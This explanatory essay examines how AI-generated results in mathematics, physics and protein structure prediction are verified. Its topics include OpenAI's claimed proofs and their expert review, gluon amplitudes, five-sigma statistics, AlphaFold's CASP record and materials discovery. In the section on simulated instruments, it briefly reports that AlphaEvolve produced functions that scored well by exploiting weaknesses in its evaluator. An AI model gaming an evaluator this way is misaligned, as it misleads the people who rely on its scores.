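Other critics objected to publishing so much at once. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first because mathematicians were already sceptical. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited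 other authors better than before.

In its defence, OpenAI says that the manuscripts are raw research data and that releasing them speeds up mathematics. It had warned that unformalised results might contain errors, and it promised to correct or withdraw faulty ones and to fund workshops and conferences. Some mathematicians were also enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who said the release began a new era. Early publication does let researchers start testing and reusing an idea at once, but a release that clearly separated the verified results from the rest and listed the failures would have the same benefit. Townsend's proposal would have delayed only the manuscripts that most needed checking.

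### Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI changed its approach for the next announcement, on 26 October, by asking outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", to organise groups to study some of the results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* lists three claims. The one in physics is related to the Yang–Mills problem.

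The computer science claim is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Known algorithms do better than trying every choice, but the hypothesis is that the time needed still grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI claims an algorithm that beats every such fraction for large enough n and also counts the solutions. Researchers have used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard, and those arguments would lose their basis if the claim is correct. The result would not settle P versus NP, because the algorithm is still slower than any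 polynomial bound.

OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement defines running time correctly. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are leading the review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They warned that their involvement was not a certification. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that nobody outside OpenAI had validated the proof by late October. The review group has not announced a verdict since.

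The mathematical claim concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the Kakeya conjecture is that it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case in 2025. The release of 6 October included a claimed proof in four dimensions, which had no Lean formalisation when Xie examined it. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves even out when averaged over time and would imply the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. OpenAI released this work directly, without a shepherd, and no independent group has confirmed it.

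AGMAI opposes the use of shepherds. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel objects that a few chosen people get early access, that the company benefits from their reputation, and that its choice of reviewers may be biased. The panel would rather have companies publish everything in a scholarly repository and pay experts to analyse it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams reduced part of the problem by asking for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to make public.

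## How are AI results in physics checked?

A theorem about an equation is certain if its premises hold, but a claim about nature also requires the equation to describe the world accurately. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations allow a fluid's speed to grow without bound. Nobody expects water to do this, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real fluids consist of molecules.

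An AI result in physics may be a formula derived within a theory, a design for an instrument, a law inferred from data or a signal in an experiment. Only the formula's derivation can be conclusively checked without measurements.

### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. For any set of particles entering and leaving a collision, physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude, and the square of its size gives the probability of that outcome. The usual method adds up Feynman diagrams, each of which stands for one way the process can happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but the terms often cancel and leave something short. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term formula, good for any number of gluons, for the case where two gluons have negative helicity and the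 rest positive. (Helicity is the direction of a particle's spin relative to its motion.)

The standard argument gives an amplitude of zero when only one gluon has negative helicity, at least for diagrams without closed loops. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which must pair with another polarisation vector or with a momentum. A convenient choice of reference direction stops the vectors from pairing with each other, and the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, too few to pair with all n vectors. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out that this choice is impossible when the momenta line up in a particular way, which they call half-collinear, so the amplitude need not vanish there.

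No particle accelerator can test the formula directly, because the alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. The formula is a statement about the theory, so physicists have to check it using the theory.

The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression already had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for a region where one gluon comes in and the others go out. It then noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. The four-gluon case is small enough to show. Write s₁₂ for the sign, +1 or −1, of a quantity calculated from the momenta of gluons 1 and 2. Leaving out some standard factors, the hand calculation gives

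½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄),

and the simplified version is

¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁).

If all four signs are −1, both expressions equal 1, but they do not agree for every pattern of signs. If s₁₂ and s₃₄ are +1 while s₂₃ and s₄₁ are −1, the first expression gives 1 and the second gives 0. The simplification still holds in the chosen region because this pattern can't occur there. In that region, a single number describes each gluon's direction, and conservation of momentum makes the incoming gluon's number a weighted average of the three outgoing ones. The pattern would require all three outgoing numbers to exceed that average.

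For n gluons, the formula has n − 2 brackets of this kind, each multiplied by ½. Each factor is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is their product.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and produced "a formal proof". Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, asked other Lean users whether this meant a Lean proof. David Michael Roberts replied that it almost certainly did not, so the proof was probably checked by people. He argued that physicists often use the phrase for an ordinary written proof, and that Mathlib lacks the particle physics that a Lean version would need.

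The decisive test was the Berends–Giele recursion, a procedure that builds each amplitude from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. In the chosen region, almost every term of the recursion vanishes, and the one that remains can be rewritten as the proposed product. This establishes the formula for every n, which checking n = 3 to 6 could not do.

The team also compared the formula with known limits. Weinberg's soft theorem requires that, as one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude become the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. For the fourth gluon, that factor is ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁). Removing this factor from the four-gluon formula leaves ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃), which is the three-gluon amplitude in this region. Failing this test would rule a formula out, but a wrong formula might still pass.

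Two of the five authors worked for OpenAI, so it matters that other physicists can repeat the derivation. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) derives the general rule that these amplitudes vanish and notes the half-collinear exception. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Guevara and colleagues say that the amplitudes' role in the wider theory is not yet understood.

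A physicist can also test a model's derivation against an answer it cannot have seen. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Physicist Teams with AI to Solve a Decades-old Physics Maze* describes how a researcher, Yin, gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high his unpublished paper on frustrated magnets, materials whose magnetic interactions cannot all be satisfied at once. He asked it to derive the underlying mathematics. For one critical equation, the model returned an expression that was more elegant than his but mathematically equivalent, so a check for identical text alone would have marked a correct answer wrong.

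### Does Yang–Mills theory exist?

Gluons obey a version of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind the modern description of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians lacked a proof that the quantum theory is well defined in four dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute made finding one part of its Millennium Prize Problems.

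One way to construct the theory is to replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, where every quantity is finite. The mathematician then has to shrink the grid's spacing to zero and let its size grow to infinity. The theory "exists" if the results approach a limit that satisfies standard axioms for a quantum field theory. The Clay problem also requires proof of a mass gap, which means that the theory has no particles below some positive mass.

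OpenAI claims to have proved only the existence part of the Millennium problem, not the mass gap, so the problem remains unsolved even if everything in its announcement is right. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's dates: a prose proof for Yang–Mills on 9 September 2026, another for quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and gluons) on 18 September, and a Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof on 16 October. The company announced all this on 26 October but withheld the 1,147-page manuscript. It gave the material to five physicists: the Nobel laureate David Gross, who led the group, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

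The five physicists wanted to be convinced before they published anything, Hindustan Times reported in early November. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory panel, called for immediate release. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and they published the code, which runs to about a million lines. They held back the prose proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand". They released it about a month after the announcement, as Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

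People still disagree about what OpenAI proved, even though the secrecy is over. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that the proof gives only "weak existence", a term from the official problem description. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on illustrates the difficulty. Its terms stay between −1 and 1, so a general theorem (compactness) guarantees that some selection of them approaches a limit. But the odd terms give the limit 1 and the even terms give −1, so we can know that a limit exists and still know very little about what it is. Similarly, a proof might show that some sequence of finer and finer grids has a limit without showing that the limit is the theory physicists use.

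Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* excludes weak existence as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit says OpenAI has not proved the mass gap or anything comparable. But Jaffe, who helped write that exclusion, was one of the five physicists who approved the result. Witten calls it a "very important milestone", according to Mint. The disagreement is about which properties the Lean theorem includes and whether they are enough. Lean cannot settle whether they are enough. It also cannot settle a related worry, raised by a commenter under Woit's first post, that someone who builds a limit from grids may have constructed, in a complicated way, a theory whose particles do not interact at all. The commenter knew of no standard list of tests that would rule this out and identify the theory as Yang–Mills.

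The proof draws on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University, who controlled how the grid theory behaves as the spacing shrinks. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) describes OpenAI's result as a construction of the continuum limit that builds partly on Balaban's papers. Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the construction by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for proving the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". A mass gap proof would also matter more to physicists, because it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons.

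OpenAI's other claims are weaker. The company announced proofs for quantum chromodynamics and for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the established theory of particles. Woit reports that the group's assessments of this material are highly incomplete. The supposed completion is a theory called SU(5), and he objects that OpenAI's version has no Higgs field, which gives particles mass in the Standard Model. Even the usual version with a Higgs field disagrees with experiment, because it predicts that protons decay faster than observations allow. A flawless existence proof would not resolve this disagreement, since a mathematically sound theory can still fail to describe our universe.

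Most results in theoretical physics never become theorems. Physicists accept them because the arguments are persuasive and the consequences agree with other knowledge. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) suggests stating the physical assumptions as explicit postulates and using Lean to check what follows from them. He tries this on the Seiberg–Witten solution, a well-known result about a relative of Yang–Mills theory for which no rigorous proof is within reach. Readers can then see exactly which assumptions to question, but Lean does not check whether those assumptions are true.

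### Instruments designed in simulation

When an AI system designs an instrument, researchers check the design with a simulation instead of a derivation. A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down long arms and recombines them. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which alters the recombined light. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published new layouts for such detectors in *Physical Review X*. Their program, Urania, varied the arrangement and settings of mirrors, lasers and other components, and a simulator calculated how sensitive each version would be.

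The best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best existing designs would. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so astronomers could see up to about 3.7 times as far.

Nobody has built one of these detectors. An optical simulation can model light and its quantum noise in a layout very accurately and still leave out much of what makes a detector hard to run. Ground motion disturbs the alignment of the mirrors, heat from the laser distorts the glass, and stray light enters the beam. An optimiser may favour designs that score well because of such omissions, just as AlphaEvolve produced irregular functions that scored well because of weaknesses in its evaluator.

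Quantum-optics experiments fit on a table, so researchers can test AI designs for them relatively quickly. Two photons are entangled if measurements on them agree more strongly than any properties they carried beforehand could explain. The standard way to entangle photons from separate sources starts with two entangled pairs and makes a joint measurement on one photon from each. Design software from Krenn's group proposed a simpler arrangement, in which nobody could tell even in principle which source had produced the photons. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built a version of this arrangement and reported in *Physical Review Letters* in December 2024 that it produced entanglement without the initial entangled pairs or the joint measurement. Unlike a simulation score, their measurements tested the design with real, imperfect sources and detectors.

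### Laws inferred from data

A formula can fit its data perfectly without describing a real pattern. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points at different horizontal positions on a graph, even if someone chose the heights by rolling dice, but it will probably miss an eleventh point chosen the same way. Anyone who infers a law from data therefore has to test it on measurements that were not used to fit it.

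Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton of Emory University trained a neural network on the paths of particles in dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small solid particles. Dusty plasma occurs in Saturn's rings and in industrial equipment. The team filmed the particles moving in three dimensions in a laboratory chamber. They built some physics into the network by giving it separate parts for drag, for outside forces such as gravity, and for the forces between particles. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2025.

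The forces between the particles are unequal. A particle higher in the flow of charged gas can attract the one below it while the lower particle repels the upper one. This does not break Newton's law of equal and opposite reactions, because the surrounding gas absorbs the difference. The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations on data held back from the fitting. It also contradicted the common assumptions that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius and that the force fades with distance at the same rate whatever the particle's size.

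The withheld data came from the same chamber and cameras as the rest, so a fault in the equipment would have affected both. A second test was less vulnerable to this problem. The researchers inferred the particles' masses from the model in two independent ways, and the results agreed. If the network had only learned quirks of the recordings, the two estimates would have been unlikely to match. Neither test shows that the law holds for plasmas with very different densities or temperatures, such as those around Saturn.

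### Five sigma and what it misses

In an experimental search, a chance fluctuation can look like a discovery. Physicists measure its size in standard deviations, written σ (sigma), which describe the typical spread of chance results. Suppose a detector should record 10,000 background events if there is no new particle. The standard deviation of such a random count is the square root of the expected number, so here σ is 100. A count of 10,200 would be a two-sigma excess, and 10,500 would be five sigma. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma or above. If there is no real effect, an excess at least that large occurs by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

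Such a strict rule makes sense because researchers test many possibilities. Among 10,000 false hypotheses, a 5% threshold passes about 500 by chance. A five-sigma threshold that counts only excesses passes

10,000 × 0.000000287 ≈ 0.003

on average, or one false discovery in about 350 such batches. But the protection depends on the number of attempts. If an AI system tried ten million false hypotheses, it would find about three five-sigma "discoveries". Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect and correct for the number of hypotheses tried.

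Machine learning already helps physicists find real signals. In 2023 the ATLAS collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced the first observation of collisions that create four top quarks at once, with a significance of 6.1 sigma. A neural network trained on simulated collisions picked out the likely events. To check that the signal was real, ATLAS physicists compared the number and pattern of selected events with what the known background processes should produce.

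That comparison fails if the estimate of the background is wrong. If the true background in the detector with 10,000 expected events is 2% higher than the physicists think, they will typically count about 10,200 events, a harmless two-sigma excess. If they collect a hundred times as much data, the expected count becomes 1,000,000 and σ becomes 1,000, but the error grows to 20,000 events, so the same 2% mistake looks like a twenty-sigma discovery. More data reduce random noise relative to the signal, but they don't remove this kind of systematic error, and they make it look more significant.

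In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos had arrived from CERN about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The significance was about six sigma, even after the team included the systematic uncertainties it knew about. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which those uncertainties did not cover. The four-top-quark result had a better safeguard because a second collaboration, CMS, saw the same process in a separate detector at 5.6 sigma. A loose cable in one detector could not have produced both results, but a mistake in the theory behind both teams' simulations might have affected both.

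## Why could protein structure predictions be trusted so quickly?

Biologists could check predicted protein structures long before anyone could predict them well. So when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted structures accurately in 2020, independent assessors were able to confirm it the same year. By 2022 researchers could look up about 200 million of its predictions, almost all for proteins whose structure nobody had measured.

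A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The prediction problem is to work out the shape from the order of the amino acids alone. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, estimate that experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose amino acid order was known.

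### An archive, a score and a blind test

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive where experimenters deposit the structures they measure. AI developers trained their models on these structures, and everyone else can compare predictions with them.

The comparison needs an agreed score. The main one is the global distance test total score, or GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines in full. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds how far apart they put the central carbon atom of each amino acid. It then works out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If the percentages are 55, 80, 90 and 95, the score is

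(55 + 80 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 80.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root, so a few large errors can dominate the result. Suppose a prediction places 95 of 100 amino acids within 0.9 Å but puts the last five, a floppy tail, 30 Å away. Its root-mean-square deviation is about 6.8 Å, the same as for a prediction that misplaces every amino acid by 6.8 Å. The first prediction scores 95 on GDT_TS and the second scores 25.

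A good score can mislead if developers already know the answers. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that best fits published structures will overestimate how well that setting predicts new structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that most tests before the 1990s used published structures, which risked biasing predictions towards the known results.

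The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) removed that risk. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked experimenters for proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. The organisers release only the sequences, and teams submit predictions. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the categories they judge, then compare the predictions with the measured structures. The organisers choose difficult cases, so a random new structure from the archive is usually easier to predict than a CASP target, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

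By 2020, the field had been using the same kind of test for 26 years, so a newcomer with a surprising result did not have to persuade anyone that the test was fair.

### AlphaFold 2 and the rounds since

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that relies heavily on evolutionary clues. It first lines up versions of a protein from many species. If a change at one position tends to accompany a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because either change alone would spoil the fit. The network builds a table of how every pair of amino acids is related. It updates the table by considering amino acids three at a time, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A later stage turns the table into coordinates, and the network feeds its output back in several times to refine it.

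At CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold's predictions had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. The next best method's median error was 2.8 Å. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by CASP14 assessors, reports that AlphaFold's models were often almost impossible to tell apart from the measured structures.

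Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that had entered the archive after they stopped collecting training data. They excluded chains with a close relative in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å, somewhat higher than at CASP, partly because they scored whole chains instead of separate sections.

Some of the experimental structures that CASP uses to judge predictions contain errors. For one CASP14 target, researchers used AlphaFold's prediction to reanalyse the laboratory data, and the revised experimental structure scored better than the original on other quality measures. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes this case and an opposite one, in which the experimental structure of a protein that moves a great deal in solution fitted the data better than AlphaFold's prediction.

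The latest round with published papers is CASP16, from 2024. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best predictions for single proteins were hardly better than those of 2022, although AlphaFold 3 had come out since then. The median GDT_TS was already above 90, and experimental error probably prevents closer agreement for most proteins. Most of the remaining difficulty is with large proteins. Of the 21 cases in which even the best prediction scored below 90, only three involved proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

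Predictions were less accurate in other categories. Many proteins work in groups called complexes, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes tested to high accuracy. Complexes of an antibody and its target are especially hard to predict because the two have not evolved together, which leaves few evolutionary clues. Almost all predictions for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, were poor unless researchers had already solved a similar structure. The archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.

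CASP has responded by looking for harder targets. Under the rule of thumb in its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP17, a target is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of it (CASP). Choosing harder targets makes sense for driving progress, but it changes what the scores mean. A low average in 2026 could reflect harder targets instead of worse methods, and a biologist could not use it to judge how a method performs on an ordinary protein.

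Teams finished submitting their CASP17 predictions by 11 September, and the first rankings emerged around the conference in Rome at the end of November. The journal papers will come later. Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and China's National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Xinhua's information came from the supercomputer centre and includes ranks but no accuracy scores, so it does not show whether predictions of complexes have improved since 2024.

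### A confidence score for each amino acid

CASP's results show how accurate a method is overall, but a biologist with one prediction needs to know how much of it is right, and which parts. AlphaFold therefore gives each residue (an amino acid in the protein chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT.

The score estimates LDDT, which measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms in the measured structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that LDDT takes the share of these distances reproduced to within each of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four shares. Part of the network learned to predict LDDT by training on proteins with measured structures, and it makes the same estimate for proteins without them.

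If a confidence score is calibrated, residues with a confidence of 90 should have an average LDDT, a measure of accuracy, of about 90. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, checked this on 2.76 million residues from recent structures that they had held back. Their fitted line gives an LDDT of 88.9 for a confidence of 90, and 69.6 for a confidence of 70. But the correlation between confidence and LDDT was 0.73, so single residues can be much more or less accurate than their confidence scores indicate.

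Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues measured the errors in ångströms in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). The last column of the table shows how the residues in their sample were distributed.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% | 86% |
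| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% | 10% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% | 2% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% | 2% |

In a sample like this one, about 130 of every 1,000 residues are off by more than 2 Å, and 86 of those have a confidence above 90. If a user accepts every residue above 90, about one in ten of the accepted residues will be wrong, which may be tolerable. The false-pass rate, the share of badly placed residues that are accepted, is much higher at about two-thirds, because nearly every residue in the sample scores above 90. In a set of harder proteins, a larger share of the badly placed residues would probably score below 90.

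The confidence a user needs depends on the purpose. An error of 1 Å hardly matters to someone comparing distantly related proteins, whose shapes may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but it can matter to a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket. Across all human proteins, AlphaFold gave 58% of residues a confidence above 70 and 36% above 90, while experiments had covered 17% of residues.

Low confidence scores are also useful, because they are often a sign that a stretch of protein may have no single structure to find. Many stretches of human protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold tends to give them low scores. In one benchmark, a randomly chosen residue from such a stretch scored lower than a randomly chosen residue from a folded one about 90% of the time.

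CASP16 tested whether confidence scores can be used to pick out the best of many attempts. For each protein, the organisers supplied about 8,040 models generated with AlphaFold. The model chosen using AlphaFold's own scores was typically only about 0.02 less accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best model in the set. With the best independent scoring methods, the gap was about 0.05.

General-purpose AI systems are not yet as good at identifying which of their answers to trust. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search biological databases and much worse when they could not. The agents did barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also lists predicting a complete structure as a clear weakness.

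Confidence scores are also less well developed for complexes, where the important question is whether two proteins meet in the right place. In 2026 a group that includes DeepMind and Nvidia added almost two million high-confidence complexes to AlphaFold's public database (The Scientist, *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*). *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's raw scores for such contacts into probabilities by comparing them with the measured quality of known cases and fitting a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. The curve gives the probability that a predicted contact meets a chosen standard.

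### Where confident predictions fail

An X-ray experiment on a protein crystal produces a map of where the electrons are, and therefore where the atoms are. Terwilliger and colleagues compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with such maps. They built the maps with help from AlphaFold predictions but not from the published structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures.

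Part of the gap arises because a prediction can get each section of a protein right but tilt one section relative to another. pLDDT depends on short distances, so it can be high for both sections even when the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for the overall arrangement. When the researchers corrected for this kind of distortion, the correlation rose to 0.67.

The rest of the gap is in finer detail. Side chains are the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry. In the parts with a confidence of at least 70, 20% of AlphaFold's side chains differed substantially from the published structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. Experimental structures of the same protein also vary slightly from crystal to crystal, but when the team compared pairs of them, the corresponding figures were only 6% and 2%.

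The same team's work also provides some of the best evidence that the predictions are useful. X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to draw a map, but a starting model can supply it if it is accurate enough. The researchers took 215 recent structures that had originally required extra experiments to obtain this information. AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting models for 208 of them, according to *AlphaFold two years on*. A starting model usually needs an error below about 1.5 Å to work, so the success rate tests the predictions' accuracy independently of CASP.

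Proteins that switch between shapes are harder to predict. A transporter may open to one side of a cell membrane and then to the other, and a single predicted structure can show only one of these states. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but teams predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one. In all five cases the archive already contained a partly similar structure, so the teams may have adapted known shapes.

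Whether a model has learned general principles or memorised examples matters most for drug design. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. At CASP16 it did this better than every competing team, with a median error just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider 1 Å a realistic requirement for a chemist deciding which compound to make next, so about half the predictions were accurate enough. However, the proteins were well-known drug targets, and the archive already held fragments of many of the ligands. The same researchers cite a benchmarking study in which accuracy fell dramatically for new kinds of complex.

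A more direct test would be to change a familiar protein's sequence so that bulky amino acids fill the pocket where a ligand normally sits. A model that has learned the physics of binding should move the ligand out of the pocket, whereas one that relies on similar training cases may put it back in the original site, even if atoms overlap.

Predictions of how strongly a ligand binds were also weak at CASP16. The best rank correlation was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs of compounds were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the teams the measured structures did not help, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main problem.

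More data may help. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, citing Nature, reports that drug companies trained the model OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and that it performed much better than models trained on public data. That improvement does not show whether the model memorises or learns general rules, since extra examples would help either way. Outsiders can investigate this only if they know what a model was trained on. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 3's weights, whereas the OpenFold project publishes its models with their training data and code.

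### Statistical trust and exact checking

A formal proof and a predicted structure earn trust in different ways.

| | Formal proof | Predicted protein structure |
|---|---|---|
| What the check compares | Each step with the rules of logic | Predicted positions with measured ones |
| What a pass establishes | That one theorem | The method's record on a sample |
| Form of the verdict | Accept or reject | A score, with a margin of error |
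| Need for a known answer | None | An experiment has to supply it |
| Effect of changing the AI system | None; the same checker works | The new version needs its own blind test |
| Main remaining risk | The formal statement differs from the intended one | The protein is unlike those tested, or has another shape in the cell |

Testing a method on a small sample can leave a large margin of error. If it succeeds on 58 of 87 randomly chosen proteins, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. A bigger sample narrows that range, but only for proteins like those in the sample, and the archive lacks many proteins that are hard to measure. Lean's kernel can check unusual theorems as reliably as familiar ones because it applies the same rules to every proof.

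CASP also depends on experimenters to find the answers. Over its first sixteen rounds, they supplied about 1,300 targets, and they would have solved most of those structures whether or not anyone tried to predict them. An open conjecture has no known answer to compare against, but a checker can verify a formal proof without one because the proof contains all the necessary information.

A predicted structure is a list of coordinates that contains no such evidence, and a wrong list can look plausible. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, only 0.2% of AlphaFold's side chains had a suspiciously unusual shape, compared with 1.5% in the published structures, even though the published structures fitted the experimental maps much better. Anyone who has to be sure of a particular structure still has to measure it.

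## What happens when every check needs a laboratory experiment?

AlphaFold's developers could test thousands of predictions at once because experimenters had already measured the answers. Most laboratory science has no such archive of measured answers, so someone has to do a new experiment for each new claim. This can take a day for a mixture of chemicals and years for a drug, and experts may then disagree about what the result means.

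### Predicted crystals and a robot that made them

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a neural network called GNoME had helped it predict 2.2 million new crystal structures. The company singled out about 380,000 as the most stable.

A compound counts as stable here if no mixture of other substances containing the same atoms has a lower energy. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −100 meV per atom (a meV is a unit of energy suited to single atoms). Equal amounts of A₃B and AB₃ contain A and B in the same proportion as AB. If their energies are −120 and −140 meV per atom, the mixture averages −130, so AB should break up into them. The lowest energies available for each ratio of A to B form a boundary called the hull, and AB lies 30 meV per atom above it.

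This check runs entirely on a computer. It assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and compares each compound only with competing compounds in the database. It can't show that a chemist could make the compound or would have a reason to. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

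A paper published at the same time seemed to supply the missing experiments. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Software chose recipes, and robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products. The paper reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

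### What an X-ray pattern shows

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced planes, and X-rays that bounce off neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles. For planes a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the condition is

2d sin θ = nλ,

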